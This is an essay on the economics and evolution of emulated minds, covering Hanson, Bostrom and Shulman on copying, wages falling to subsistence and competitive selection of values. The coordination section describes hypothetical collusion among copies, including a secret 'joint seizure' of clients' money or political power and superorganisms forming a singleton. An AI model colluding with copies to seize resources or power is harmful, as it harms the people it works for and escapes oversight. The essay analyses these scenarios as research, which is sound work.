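# Competition Without Collusion in Scenarios of Emulated and Other Digital Minds

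## What are the emulation-economy and evolutionary scenarios?

A whole brain emulation is a hypothetical computer model of a particular human brain, accurate enough to behave as that person would. Since the 1990s, a few writers have tried to work out what would happen if emulations became cheap and people could copy them like other software. The best-known accounts describe much the same world, in which very large numbers of digital minds compete for work and resources, the law mostly holds, and nobody governs the whole. Some of these accounts are bleak, and describe how minds could end up working for bare subsistence, or a rich economy could end up with no conscious beings left in it, without any revolt or theft.

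### Emulation, copying and Malthus

In *The Future of Human Evolution*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2004) describes a way to make an emulation. Technicians freeze a brain, slice it and scan each slice at high resolution. Software then reconstructs a three-dimensional map of the neurons and their connections, and a large enough computer simulates this network using models of how the neurons and connections work.

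In *If Uploads Come First*, the economist Robin Hanson (1994) likens brain emulation to porting a program to a new machine. A programmer can port software without understanding how it works, as long as she understands the language it is written in. Similarly, the makers of an emulation need good models of small brain parts but do not need to know how those parts together form a mind. Hanson therefore thought emulation might arrive before anyone designed a human-level artificial intelligence from scratch. He called such an emulation an upload, and later an em. He left open whether an upload would feel anything, noting only that it would have to act as if it did.

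The economic consequences come mostly from copying. An operator can copy the state of an emulated brain to a second machine, creating two identical minds that then diverge as they have different experiences. The copy already has the original's education and skills, so it can start work at once, whereas a human child needs a couple of decades. Bostrom estimates that a population of uploads could double in days or less.

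Bostrom (2009) summarises an argument by the English political economist Thomas Robert Malthus (1766–1834). When the lives of the poor improve, more of their children survive. Population then outgrows the food supply, people starve, and most of the survivors end up back at subsistence, the income that just keeps them alive. Competition is therefore called Malthusian when population grows until average income falls to about subsistence. For a digital mind, subsistence means pay that just covers the hardware, energy and upkeep needed to keep it running.

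The last two hundred years look like a refutation, since population and average income both rose. In his 2004 essay Bostrom explains the anomaly by two brakes on population. Most people do not want as many children as they could support, and human bodies reproduce slowly. Output could therefore grow faster than the number of people sharing it. Copying removes the biological brake immediately. The other one wears away over time, because minds that like making copies of themselves come to outnumber minds that don't. (Malthus was less gloomy than his reputation, as Bostrom points out: in the second edition of his essay on population he called the prospects far from entirely disheartening.)

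In a multipolar world, many independent agents hold power and none controls the rest. The opposite is a singleton, which *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) defines as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. This agency can fend off any internal or external threat to its supremacy and can control the main features of its domain, including taxation and territory.

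All singletons can solve problems that require everyone to act together, but they can take different forms. A world republic, a world dictatorship or a sufficiently powerful machine would be a singleton. A moral code might be one too, if it told its followers to favour one another and enough agents followed it that the holdouts found it in their interest to join. A government of the whole Earth would not be one if independent space colonies lay within reach.

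### Five texts

Hanson's 1994 article in the magazine *Extropy* is the earliest of the main texts and the most confident. He argues that if emulation comes before human-level artificial intelligence, the upload population will explode, wages will fall sharply, and selection will once again shape what people value, whatever else has changed by then. He calls this scenario "rather likely". He also advocates accepting uploads, or at worst taxing them, arguing that total wealth should rise and so nearly everyone could gain.

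In his 2004 essay, Bostrom uses Hanson's economics of uploading to argue against what he calls the Panglossian view, the belief that because evolution has so far produced ever more complex and conscious creatures, it will go on producing things worth having. He describes two scenarios. In one, uploads hand over more and more of their mental functions to specialised modules until no conscious being remains. In the other, the workers stay conscious but do nothing except drudgery. Bostrom says he is not claiming that this will happen. He argues that if competition leads that way by default, only a singleton could prevent it, and he thinks there is no strong reason to believe either that competition does lead that way or that it doesn't.

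In *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, Carl Shulman (2010) considers how copies of the same person would treat one another, a question both earlier texts mostly left alone. He argues that competition would favour what he calls superorganisms, groups of related emulations whose members accept deletion for the group's aims. Such groups might override human values, and might also make a singleton easier to build. Shulman calls the paper a very brief sketch. Like Bostrom's essay, it describes where competitive pressures would lead unless some global authority held them back.

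Bostrom returned to the subject in chapter 11 of his book *Superintelligence* (2014). *Superintelligence 17*, a summary written for an online reading group, lists the chapter's starting conditions: cheap substitutes for human workers, introduced quickly, with little regulation and strong protection of property. The substitutes may be emulations or other artificial minds. The chapter explores what these conditions might lead to. In a passage that a blog reprinted in 2017 under the heading *Would Maximally Efficient Work Be Fun?*, Bostrom imagines a worker on a steep treadmill who will get no break until she dies decades later. He does not claim that things would be like this, only that we do not know they wouldn't be. He also allows that joyful eagerness may turn out to be the most productive mood, in which case the emulation economy could be close to paradise.

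In the same chapter, Bostrom describes, as an extreme case, a society of economic miracles with nobody there to benefit, which he calls a Disneyland with no children. Ten years earlier, the 2004 essay had described an "uninhabited society" in nearly the same words, but without the Disneyland comparison. Scott Alexander's blog post *Growing Children For Bostrom's Disneyland* (2014) places the passage in a future much like Hanson's, with billions or trillions of digital agents in Malthusian competition. Alexander reports that Hanson tends to think such a future is not necessarily so bad. Alexander thinks it is terrible, and suspects that Bostrom, despite his hedging, agrees with him.

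Hanson's book *The Age of Em* (2016) assumes that emulations are cheap to make and applies standard results from physics, economics and other fields to work out the details of the world that follows. In this world, the economy doubles every few weeks, and the whole era may last only a year or two of calendar time. All the emulations copied from one original human form a clan, and most wages go to the thousand most productive clans. Most of the work is done by spurs, which are copies made for a short task and then ended or retired.

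When Hanson had to choose an assumption, he chose either the most likely one or the simplest to analyse. He assumed competitive markets with low regulation on this basis. I would therefore class the book as a baseline in its method, although it often reads like a forecast. It would be a mistake to cite it as evidence that markets in such a world would be competitive.

Because of these differences, showing that the scenario is improbable weakens Hanson's 1994 article but leaves most of Bostrom's 2004 argument intact. Bostrom needed only to make the bad outcome credible enough to worry a complacent reader.

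### Four shared premises

The texts all assume, though not equally firmly, that there are many independent minds, copying is cheap, there is no common government, and the law mostly holds.

Cheap copying is the firmest assumption, since without it the number of uploads would not explode and little of the scenario would remain. Hanson noted in 1994 that even with the technology, the population will explode only if enough uploads want copies, can pay for them, and have permission to make them.

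The minds in these scenarios are less independent than they appear. In Hanson's early article, billions of copies of the first few dozen uploads fill almost every job, so these workers share only a few dozen personalities. He did not claim to know how such copies would get along, and wrote that some families might be very loyal while others might fight constantly. By 2016 he described clans acting as units in finance, politics and labour negotiations. Shulman goes furthest, describing competition between groups he calls superorganisms, whose members hardly compete with one another.

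Nobody in this literature treats the absence of a common government as inevitable. Hanson's *The Age of Em* describes a worldwide limit on copying as possible but hard to enforce, because it would take strong surveillance, which is difficult to manage. Shulman expects emulations to try to build a singleton if they can. Bostrom, who wrote the two bleakest multipolar scenarios, said in 2005 that he thought it more likely than not that intelligent life from Earth would eventually form a singleton.

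The texts differ most on law. *Superintelligence* takes strong property rights as a starting condition. Hanson expects something like them to hold in practice, with humans living much as retirees do today, whom the young rarely rob or kill. In 2004, Bostrom doubted that what he called eudaemonic agents, which keep consciousness and spend some resources on things worth having for their own sake, could stop fitter competitors from taking their property in the long run. He added that the outcome would be a disaster even if they could, because the competitors would still take all the resources that nobody yet owned. Shulman describes law within each country and something closer to an arms race between countries.

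### Three things "coordination" can mean

All of these works discuss whether digital minds would act together, but "coordination" can refer to quite different acts. To distinguish them, suppose an accountant agrees to be emulated, and a thousand copies of her now keep the books of a thousand firms. Each copy costs a dollar an hour to run, and each firm pays three dollars an hour for its copy.

The copies might form a wage cartel by agreeing not to work for less than three dollars or make further copies. Firms would then pay more than they otherwise would, even though nobody has stolen anything. But the agreement binds only the thousand copies who made it, so it collapses if copies of another accountant offer to do the books for two dollars.

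Or the copies might attempt a joint seizure, in which all thousand move their clients' money into accounts they control on an agreed night. This requires secrecy, a single well-timed act, and a way to survive everyone else's response, but unlike a wage cartel, it doesn't require lasting discipline about prices. A seizure of political power would work the same way, with more to gain. Wage cartels and joint seizures are both collusion, meaning an agreement among digital minds against the interests of outsiders.

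Unlike a cartel, a common government has authority over every clan and every country. It could cap the number of copied accountants or tax each new one. The thousand may never have agreed on anything, and some may resent the cap, but neither they nor their rivals can opt out of it. The cap could leave the wage at three dollars, the same as under the cartel. But even if cartels always collapse, the cap might not, because it does not depend on anyone's promise to hold out for more.

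An author can therefore deny one of these and allow another without contradiction, and most do. Bostrom's 2004 essay describes robbery, up to and including a coup, but no wage cartel, and it recommends a common government as the remedy. Shulman thinks that a superorganism could limit its own numbers to keep its profits up, which amounts to a cartel inside one lineage. He also thinks that rival superorganisms could police treaties well enough to merge into a singleton. In Hanson's later book, clans bargain over labour and form shifting political coalitions, but a global limit on copying remains hard to achieve.

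In the 1994 article, Hanson discusses for several paragraphs whether uploads might take over by force, and judges that such revolts would be rare. He covers a conspiracy over wages in a thirteen-word footnote. He writes in the main text that wages will fall if even "a few" uploads are willing to keep copying themselves, and he explains in the footnote that "a few" means enough of them that they cannot effectively conspire to keep wages high.

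## Why would copying push wages to subsistence?

Hanson's argument that a few willing uploads could bring down everyone's wages starts with one lawyer and one offer.

### The contract lawyer

In his 1994 article, Hanson imagines an upload who practises contract law and does not care whether more people like her exist. Somebody offers to pay for a copy of her. She would keep her job, her spouse and her paintings, and the copy would start from scratch. Hanson thinks she might well agree if she expected the copy to find life "worth living", meaning better than never having existed. That depends mostly on whether the copy's wages, plus interest on whatever it starts with, would pay for some minimum standard of living.

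A copy can even start in debt. Suppose contract lawyers earn $10 an hour and a new computer brain costs $20,000. For every hour it works, the copy needs $1 to cover its power, its upkeep and the plainest life it would accept. Ignoring interest, it could repay a $20,000 loan after about 2,200 hours of work. At a wage of $2 an hour, repayment would take 20,000 hours, still well within a career of 50,000 hours. Lending stops making sense only when the wage falls to about $1.40, because repayment would then take the copy's whole career. Hanson notes that the original lawyer or anyone else could make the loan, and that the lender might share the risk, as in a joint investment.

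Hanson argues that, however the lawyer feels about having copies around, there is some expected income above which she will agree to another. That income is lower the more she likes the company and higher the more she dislikes the competition.

Suppose a thousand uploads practise contract law, and 999 of them refuse to make copies who would earn less than $5 an hour. If they were human, the one exception could take only one low-paid job, and the rest would hardly notice. But an upload can fill every vacancy with copies of herself. While the wage is above $1.40, another copy is worth making, and the new copy finds work by charging a little less. The other 999 can match her price or leave the trade. Eventually there are more contract lawyers than before, a large share of them are copies of her, and many of the originals have lost their work. The typical upload's preferences therefore have almost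 no effect on the wage. *“Evicting” brain emulations*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias, gives the general rule that copying continues until one more emulation adds about as much to output as she costs.

Hanson adds in a footnote that he means the lowest wage per unit of work, not per hour. A lawyer who drafts three contracts an hour and wants $3 an hour charges $1 per contract, and so beats one who drafts one contract an hour and wants $1.50. The lineage that takes over therefore need not be the one willing to accept the lowest hourly wage.

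In *Superintelligence 18*, a later discussion in the online reading group on Bostrom's book, one participant argues that some people would consent to being copied with almost no assurances about what happened to the copy, because they would not identify with it. The participant thinks there are probably many such people already. They care less about their copies than Hanson's lawyer, who wants the copy to be glad it exists, but their willingness to be copied lowers the wage just as effectively.

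Hanson does not expect wages to fall everywhere at once. Early uploads would lack good bodies, which protects janitors for longer than programmers. People learn most jobs by watching co-workers, which takes time. A large family of copies may also think too much alike to do well in creative trades, although in contract law a reputation for uniform work could be an advantage. Where no upload has the right training, a lender can pay for it, as long as the wage in that trade covers the extra cost. Most of these obstacles therefore only delay the fall in wages, but sameness of thought could keep wages up permanently in any trade that needs many different minds.

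The loans also need a legal system that lets lenders collect. Hanson suggests that lenders could refuse any upload whose copies had deliberately defaulted, or lend to a whole copy family at once, but he says the law would have to allow such terms. Without them, only copies with rich sponsors would get started, and wages would fall more slowly.

### What goes into the wage

Hanson later described the level at which wages settle as a sum of costs. In io9's *What will life be like when digital brains outnumber humans?*, an interview from the time when he was writing *The Age of Em*, he says what happens once factories can turn out computers for ems quickly. The wage for each type of job falls to the cost of the hardware and of running it, plus a share of the training cost, plus whatever extra it takes to get two productive ems to compete for the work. Per hour, this comes to:

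hourly wage = hardware and running cost + training cost ÷ (number of copies × hours each copy works) + premium needed to attract a rival

Suppose it costs $1,000,000 to train an accountant, and 10,000 copies of her then work 50,000 hours each. Spread over those 500 million hours, training adds $0.002 an hour. If hardware and running costs are $1 an hour, training raises the hourly cost by only 0.2 per cent. A human accountant with the same training cost and career length would need to charge $20 an hour just to recover that cost. Training costs still matter in small trades. If there is work for only ten copies, training adds $2 an hour and triples the wage from $1 to $3.

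Talent would earn even less than training. In a passage from *The Age of Em* reprinted on the economics site Econlib, Hanson explains that copying makes the most gifted ems as plentiful as any others, so employers have little reason to pay extra for talent. Firms today limit how many lawyers they hire because lawyers are expensive. In the em economy, they would hire more lawyers and fewer janitors.

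The hardware cost depends heavily on how much an em rests, because a resting em still needs a computer. An em who works eight hours and rests for sixteen uses three hours of computer time for each hour of work, whereas a spur who works eight hours and then ends uses only one. If computer time costs a dollar an hour, the subsistence wage is $3 an hour for the em who rests and $1 an hour for the spur. Hanson told io9 that spurs would do most of the work because of this saving.

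The premium the best clan can charge depends on how much better it is than the second best. Hanson estimates this gap in *Boost For Being Best*, a draft addition to the paperback of his book. If ability follows a bell curve, the best of ten billion people is on average 6.4 standard deviations above the mean, and the runner-up is only about 0.15 standard deviations behind. Using the spread of present-day wages, Hanson concludes that the best person at a task is four to five times as productive as the median person but only a little over 3 per cent more productive than the second best. If the best clan charges a premium larger than that 3 per cent, employers switch to the runner-up.

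Taken as time off, the 3 per cent would give each worker about 20 extra minutes a day. Hanson thinks this is an underestimate, partly because most abilities have more extreme cases than a bell curve implies, and partly because the top few clans could probably coordinate to some extent. His final estimate is two to six extra minutes of leisure per hour of work.

Ten billion candidates is the most competitive case, and an em economy would begin with far fewer. But Hanson estimates in *The Age of Em* that once about 1,000 scanned humans are competing for jobs and about 1,000 useful mind tweaks (small adjustments to an emulated brain) are available, almost all wages should be within a factor of four of the cost of renting em hardware and its utilities.

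A thousand scans and a thousand tweaks allow up to a million variants. Many would be useless, but a larger field makes it more likely that any given job has two candidates of nearly equal ability. The estimate is therefore a judgement about when the premium for a rival becomes small in most trades, and there are no ems to check it against. It also assumes, as Hanson states in the Econlib passage, that enough ems are willing to copy themselves to fill new jobs and that they have not organised to avoid competing with each other.

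If wages can be up to four times subsistence, an em with costs of $1 an hour could earn as much as $4 and keep three quarters of her pay. In 2016 a reviewer on the blog Bayesian Investor asked whether wages near subsistence meant 1 per cent or 50 per cent above it, and thought Hanson hinted at 50 per cent. The reviewer worried that short summaries of the book would leave out this distinction, and most of them have. It matters because an em can save a little or work shorter hours if she earns 50 per cent above subsistence, but not if she earns only 1 per cent above it.

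### Exponential copying and polynomial space

In a 2004 essay, Bostrom makes the Malthusian argument that no economy could grow as fast as a population of uploads who copy themselves freely. If a government guaranteed every upload a minimum income and put no limit on copying, it would soon go bankrupt, however fast its economy grew. Without such a guarantee, income would fall until uploads could no longer afford to copy themselves often.

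Settling space would not change this. In a footnote, Bostrom considers a civilisation that expands in every direction at the speed of light. It gains new resources only at the surface of a growing sphere, so its rate of gain rises with the square of time and its total resources with the cube. A population that grows exponentially would eventually outgrow those resources. Between the thousandth and the two-thousandth year of expansion, the volume of the sphere would grow eightfold, while a population that doubled only once a century would grow 1,024-fold. The matter and energy available per upload would fall to less than a hundredth of the earlier amount, even with copying far slower than Bostrom expects.

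This shows that there is a ceiling, but not when anyone would reach it. Engineers may keep getting more output from each kilogram of matter for a long time, and may reduce what each mind needs. The argument also assumes that somebody keeps making copies even as each copy's share shrinks. Whether anyone would depends on what sort of uploads competition selects.

### When machines replace workers

Machines have mostly raised wages for two centuries, and anyone who expects copied minds to lower them has to explain the difference. Hanson, in *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*, does so with a small growth model. Output is

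Y = A L^α K^β M^γ

where A is the general level of technology, L is labour, M is ordinary computers and K is all other capital. The exponents are fractions that set how much each input contributes. In a competitive market a worker earns what one more worker would add to output, which in this equation is αY/L.

If a firm buys bookkeeping software, it adds to M. Output rises while the number of workers stays the same, so the wage goes up. Economists say that the software complements labour. If the firm instead runs another copy of its accountant, the copy replaces labour. It adds to L, and output rises by a smaller proportion than the number of workers, so the wage goes down.

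At first, running a machine worker costs more than it earns, so nobody builds one, and wages rise with output per person, as they have in recent history. Once computers are cheap enough, investors build machine workers until a unit of hardware earns the same whether it does a worker's job or runs ordinary software. From then on, the wage equals the rental cost of the hardware, which covers interest and the machine's loss of value as newer ones get cheaper. This rental cost is the first item in Hanson's later formula. If interest rates are steady and computer prices halve every two years, the wage also halves every two years.

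In Hanson's main example, the economy grows by 4.3 per cent a year before machine workers arrive, doubling every 16 years. Afterwards it grows by 45 per cent a year, doubling every 18 months. Over ten years at the later rates, output would grow about ninetyfold and the wage would fall to a thirty-second of its starting level. The number of workers would have to grow nearly 2,900-fold. The model therefore produces both extreme wealth and very low pay without theft or monopoly.

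In a more gradual version, Hanson ranks all jobs by how much better humans are at them than machines. Machines first take the jobs where the human advantage is smallest, then move up the ranking. Each job makes the others more valuable, so while machines do only some of the work, humans in the remaining jobs gain. If there is a limit to how much better humans are at the last jobs, their wages eventually fall almost as fast as computer prices. If there is no limit and the human advantage rises steeply enough towards the top of the ranking, wages can keep rising.

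Machines could take over jobs quickly. Suppose jobs are ranked by how large an advantage humans have over machines, and the advantage is three times as large three quarters of the way up the ranking as it is one quarter of the way up. If computer prices halve every two years and output per human grows by 22 per cent a year, machines could go from doing a quarter of all jobs to doing three quarters in four years.

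Hanson also allows for work that only humans can do, perhaps because customers enjoy the status of being served by a real human. If such work remains a steady 5 per cent of output, the economy still doubles every 27 months, and human wages rise with it.

### Would human wages fall too?

In 2025, Matthew Barnett made a related argument about ordinary human workers in Epoch AI's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*. He defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as technology that can replace humans in every kind of work. Like Hanson, he takes the wage to be what one more worker adds to output. His central point is that some inputs to production, such as land, are in fixed supply. Doubling all inputs, including land, would double output and leave wages unchanged, but when only workers and machines double, output less than doubles and wages fall.

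Suppose the exponents are 0.6 for labour, 0.3 for capital and 0.1 for land. If the number of workers rises a thousandfold and nothing else changes, the wage falls to about a sixteenth of its original level. This resembles the short-run danger Barnett describes, in which AGI spreads much faster than railways and factories can grow. But he admits that this simple case could be misleading, because AGI would also help to build the factories. If capital rises a thousandfold too, the wage only halves, and a doubling of productivity would cancel the loss.

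Barnett therefore accepts that wages could rise for many years after AGI arrives, but he is pessimistic about the long run because he thinks productivity cannot grow forever. Growth of just 1 per cent a year for 30,000 years would multiply it by about 10^129, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Once progress has nearly stopped, every further increase in the number of workers lowers the wage, without enough productivity growth to offset the fall. Starvation used to put a floor under human wages, because it reduced the number of workers and pushed wages back up. But AGI workers could go on multiplying at wages too low to feed a human. Barnett guesses that human wages have a 1 in 3 chance of falling below subsistence before 2045 and a 2 in 3 chance before 2125.

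The usual reply is comparative advantage, the principle that two parties gain by trading even if one is better at everything. Barnett answers that the gain may be too small to buy enough food. *AGI Will Not Make Labor Worthless* concedes this point but argues for the opposite conclusion. It reasons that humans and AIs are imperfect substitutes, that technology and capital will make human workers more productive, and that people who own AIs will spend their gains on things humans can provide. The post contrasts workers with horses, which engines replaced almost completely and which could not use the new machinery. It presents the case as plausible and historically supported, but not as a proof.

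Emulations weaken the first of these replies, because a copy of a human mind is as close a substitute for a human worker as anyone could build. The reply would then depend on customers preferring human service, as in Hanson's human-only jobs, and on that service keeping its share of spending as the economy grew.

Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* offers a different reason for hope, which is that a larger population elsewhere can raise wages. Italians, for example, earn more than they would if they were the only people in the world. But the essay accepts that wages could still fall to zero because of "time and other scarce complements", which is consistent with Barnett's worry about land. Much of the disagreement is about how likely and how far off that outcome is.

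*Applying traditional economic thinking to AGI* sets out two principles that seem to conflict. The first is that an economy has no fixed stock of work, so artificial workers should keep finding valuable things to do and the price of labour should stay high. The second is that artificial workers are manufactured goods, and manufacturers keep making more until the price falls to the cost of production.

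Em wages can be high and still be at subsistence if running an em is expensive. When ems are valuable, people build more of them and bid up the price of the chips and power they run on. The ems then earn high wages but spend nearly all of them on hardware and power. A human who does the same work for the same wage does not have these expenses, so she may live well.

Cheap copying, willing copies and open competition are enough to push em wages to subsistence, even if land is not fixed and technical progress continues. Human wages depend on whether production runs short of a resource that can't be increased, and on whether technology improves fast enough to compensate. Even with land fixed, continued progress could hold human wages up for centuries. If progress stops while the number of minds keeps growing, human wages will fall, and they will fall faster the more production depends on land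 and energy.

Energy links the two cases. Hanson expects ems on efficient hardware to spend about as much on power and cooling as on renting the hardware. Scarce energy would therefore raise the wage at which copying stops, and a human worker would gain in money terms. But she also needs food, and Barnett points out that much of the land that grows it could hold computers instead. If enough digital minds bid for that land, food could cost more than a human can earn.

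## What would competition select for?

As wages fall, the mix of people doing the work changes too. In Hanson's example, the copies who take over contract law all share one lawyer's feelings about copying, hardship and work, which is why Hanson expected natural selection to shape human values again.

### Lenders as breeders

An upload's copy starts with all of the original's values, whereas children get only some of theirs from their parents and the rest from friends, teachers and books. Hanson therefore expects ideas that spread from person to person to offset selection less among uploads than among humans. Selection would also be much faster. The few centuries of rising incomes cover only about a dozen human generations, but if an upload population can double in days, as Bostrom estimates, it could double a dozen times in a month or two.

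Investors would speed up selection further because they can refuse to lend to a lineage they expect to be less productive, whereas natural selection removes it only after it has failed. Hanson expects lenders to seek out the few capable people with the most extreme and pliable values, since they are the most likely to repay. Someone who would happily draft contracts for fifty years is a safer borrower than someone who might leave for another pursuit. An unscrupulous investor could also run the same saved mind repeatedly, using drugs or even torture, to find out what makes it more productive. Hanson does not advocate this, and he suspects that people already vary enough to make it unnecessary.

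Copying could therefore spread the values of a few unusual people through the workforce without any individual changing her mind. After this first shift, change would slow to the rate at which individuals' values drift with age or adjust to extreme circumstances.

Hanson predicts that, over many rounds of copying, selection would favour values that bring a lineage the highest long-term return on its investments, whether it invests in copies, skills or leisure. An upload who is reluctant to copy herself falls behind, but one who makes copies for their own sake eventually does too. Her copies are more numerous at first, but if each earns less than the same money would have earned elsewhere, her lineage has less to spend on the next round and eventually trails in both wealth and numbers.

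Hanson therefore does not expect uploads to become as poor as possible. They would still take holidays that raised their later output enough to cover the cost. They would stop spending on "frills", which do not cover their cost in this way. Children would mostly count as frills, because experienced adults can supply fresh perspectives more cheaply.

Attitudes to death would change as well. Suppose a new copy has a small chance of making a fortune but will most likely run out of money and lose its hardware. Many people would refuse to make such a copy. Others would see its end as something like forgetting a party because they were drunk, and Hanson expects their lineages to win. But a lineage that kept staking everything on bets that either tripled its money or lost it all would almost certainly end up with nothing, even though it would do well on average. Hanson predicts, roughly, that uploads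 would value the logarithm of their returns over short periods, which would make them cautious about bets that could ruin them.

All this is selection among lineages, so it may also favour copies who cooperate with one another.

### Why present tastes are a poor guide

People today do not try to have as many descendants as possible. If they did, Bostrom observes, men would donate as much sperm as they could and women would donate eggs. Humans evolved desires for sex and for looking after children, which used to be enough to produce offspring. Contraception now lets people have sex without having children, and selection has not had time to respond. Bostrom calls this an evolutionary disequilibrium.

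If technology and society stayed as they are, Bostrom expects the gap would close. People might evolve a direct wish for descendants or a strong dislike of birth control, and culture might produce these attitudes before genetic evolution did. The Hutterites, a religious group who oppose birth control, average nine children per woman. Bostrom also cites a finding that university-educated women leave 35 per cent fewer descendants than women with less than seven years of schooling.

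Hanson reasons similarly. He thinks our liking for comfort, leisure, adventure and friendship suited our ancestors' circumstances, and he writes in *The Age of Em* that future individuals must eventually go back to being adaptive and poor. Neither author can infer from this which tastes would replace ours, but the argument undermines the comforting assumption that people will always enjoy friendship and music because they always have.

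### The Mindless Outsourcers

Bostrom's first scenario begins with some people uploading and making many copies of themselves. Neuroscience and artificial intelligence gradually advance until engineers can isolate part of one mind, such as its skill at arithmetic, and connect it to parts of other minds. These modules may need training before they can communicate. A module that follows a common standard can work with more partners and so earns more, which encourages standardisation. If several standards survive, some modules specialise in translating between them.

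Uploads then start to pay for mental work they used to do themselves. One stops doing arithmetic because she can rent an arithmetic module when she has accounts to prepare. Later she hires a language module to put her thoughts into words. Finally, she pays a certified executive module to scan her goals and manage her affairs. Each purchase is voluntary and saves her money. Some uploads prefer to keep their faculties, much as hobbyists today grow their own vegetables, but more efficient uploads gradually outcompete them.

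Competition may leave single modules, vast colonies of them, or minds about as complex as ours with a completely different structure. Bostrom asks whether we would value any of these. Most people value a corporation or a state only for what it does for conscious beings, and see nothing wrong with erasing a piece of computer code. If neither the modules nor the systems built from them could feel anything, the society would be rich and intricate but contain no conscious beings. For Bostrom, the catastrophe would be that the machines lacked consciousness, not that they had replaced biological humans, since a conscious mind running on silicon would matter just as much.

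In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom reworked this into the passage about a Disneyland with no children, under the heading "Unconscious outsourcers?" *Superintelligence 18* summarises the surrounding argument as saying that artificial minds may not be conscious if consciousness is not the most effective way for them to earn wages.

Bostrom claims in the passage that a society could be wealthy, intelligent and complex without anyone there to enjoy it. He does not say that such a society is likely or that machines cannot be conscious. He also does not object to unconscious machines as such. In the 2004 essay, he allows that property-owning robots without feelings could help eudaemonic agents if the robots increased the total resources available to those agents.

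### From efficiency to unconsciousness

Whether competition leads to an empty society depends first on whether dismantling a mind saves money. Bostrom acknowledges that it might not. An arithmetic module might need tailoring to the language module, and both to the executive module, so that the most efficient bundle of abilities is about the size of a human mind. He points to the economics of the firm, which studies why companies do some work themselves and buy in the rest. If an upload saves 20 cents an hour by renting an arithmetic module but spends 30 cents on translating for it, she will keep her own. Bostrom replies only that we have no strong reason to expect human-sized bundles to be the most efficient. Even if the human mind is the best design for neurons, a different design may be best for software that can copy modules and send large amounts of data between them.

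Hanson puts more weight on this obstacle. In his 1994 article, he notes that evolution built the brain largely by leaving old, complex systems alone and building new ones around them. In *The Age of Em*, he assumes that emulated brains remain poorly understood, so engineers can make a limited set of useful tweaks but cannot usefully reorganise them. His ems therefore remain recognisably human and still fall in love.

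Hanson does not expect this to last. In the 1994 article, he says that the upload era would end when designers could build human-level artificial intelligence cheaply enough, or could modify minds substantially by merging copies or splitting off parts of them. In the later book, the era lasts a year or two, which would feel like one or two thousand years to ems running at the typical speed. I read his view as a reason to expect a delay before Bostrom's first scenario, not as a reason to think it won't happen. The delay would be shorter if artificial intelligence advanced quickly without emulation.

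Even if dismantling minds is profitable, it might not remove consciousness. People who leave arithmetic to calculators are still conscious. The most important module to buy is the executive module, and one taken from a human mind might have experiences of its own. The society would then still have conscious inhabitants, though strange ones. Bostrom's scenario of a society without consciousness requires that a system can manage goals, money and plans efficiently without feeling anything.

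Buyers in a competitive market judge a module only by its output and its price. Consciousness will survive if it comes with the kind of processing that makes a good executive, even though nobody is paying for it, but sellers will drop it if it makes the module more expensive. Bostrom has no theory of consciousness that would settle which is true. One participant in the *Superintelligence 18* discussion remarked that we do not understand the physical basis of our good qualities well enough to say whether very different physical systems would share them. That ignorance is enough for Bostrom's purpose, but it would not support a forecast that consciousness will disappear.

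Scott Alexander was much more certain in his 2014 response, *Growing Children For Bostrom's Disneyland*. He writes that brutal competition, combined with the ability to edit one's own and others' minds, necessarily removes whatever is not as productive as possible, including love, family and art. Given unlimited editing and enough time, this seems right to me, except for any love or art that adds at least as much to productivity as it takes away. He and Hanson therefore differ mainly on how much editing is possible.

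Alexander then looks for a hopeful outcome. He imagines the end state as a mass of tiny, very fast agents acting mostly on reflex, so predictable that an outsider might mistake their economy for a new kind of physics. Patterns might form in it, as they do in Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that follow a few simple rules. Some patterns might copy themselves, evolve and eventually think. No agent would have to do anything unproductive for this to happen, because the patterns would consist of productive activity. Alexander describes the second half of the post as "total crackpottery". His hope also depends on the same unanswered question about which arrangements of matter are conscious, and the outcome would not help the minds that competition had already stripped down.

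### All work and no fun

In Bostrom's second scenario, the workers stay conscious. People enjoy jokes, games, art, sex, conversation, food and friendship because these activities, or the dispositions behind them, helped their ancestors survive and reproduce. In an upload economy, the fittest way to live might instead be intense, repetitive, nonstop work, perhaps to improve the eighth decimal place of some measure of output. This scenario requires much less than the first. Lenders only have to prefer workers who do not want time off, and nobody has to take a mind apart or rely on a theory of consciousness. Whether such lives would be worth living is a separate question, because a worker selected for drudgery might like it.

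Bostrom considers one reason to think play and art would survive. A peacock's tail is a handicap that only a healthy bird can bear, so it is a hard-to-fake signal of health. Much human display may work the same way, showing intelligence, wealth or loyal allies. A recent change in circumstances cannot alone explain these habits, since people in the Pleistocene had many of them too. Future minds will also need to judge one another, so they might continue to write poems.

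Bostrom gives three replies. First, many displays in nature exist to attract mates, but uploads would reproduce by copying. Second, there may be ways to prove one's quality that use fewer resources. Banks already rely more on statements and ownership certificates than on a customer's Rolex, and display would be even less necessary if an auditor could inspect a mind directly. Third, some displays have no value in themselves, and Bostrom writes that future signals might be more like a toad's croak than a nightingale's song. Kwakiutl chiefs in the American Northwest competed at potlatch ceremonies by destroying large amounts of their own wealth.

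The reply about mates is weaker for early emulations than for later minds, because an em would keep her romantic tastes even if they had nothing to do with reproduction. Hanson expects demand for sex and lasting couples to continue. The point about auditors also faces an objection. In *Superintelligence 18*, one participant suggested that if people use education mainly to show that they conform, switching to a better signal is hard, presumably because the first person to switch looks like a nonconformist.

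Hanson's own forecast falls between the hope and the replies. He thinks ems would show off less than we do, because they would be poorer and know each other better. But he expects clans to pay for some young members to do impressive things, so that their many older copies can boast about it. If he is right, some art would survive, made by a few clan members on behalf of millions.

### Two ways to be outcompeted

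In both scenarios eudaemonic agents lose to fitter rivals, which Bostrom says could mean two things. The rivals might gradually acquire everything the eudaemonic agents own, until no eudaemonic agents are left. Or the eudaemonic agents might survive, perhaps without declining in number, while their share of the population and of total wealth keeps shrinking.

Suppose a group of strivers reinvest everything and double their wealth every month. Everyone else spends something on leisure and achieves only 0.9 doublings a month. The strivers start with 0.1 per cent of all wealth, so the others have 999 times as much. To draw level, the strivers must gain just under ten doublings on the others. They gain a tenth of a doubling each month, so this takes about 100 months.

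| Month | Strivers' share of all wealth | Wealth of the leisure group, compared with its start |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% | 1 |
| 50 | 3.1% | 2^45 times as much |
| 100 | 50.6% | 2^90 times as much |
| 200 | 99.9% | 2^180 times as much |

The leisure group grows richer every month, and nobody takes anything from it, but after 200 months it holds only a thousandth of all wealth.

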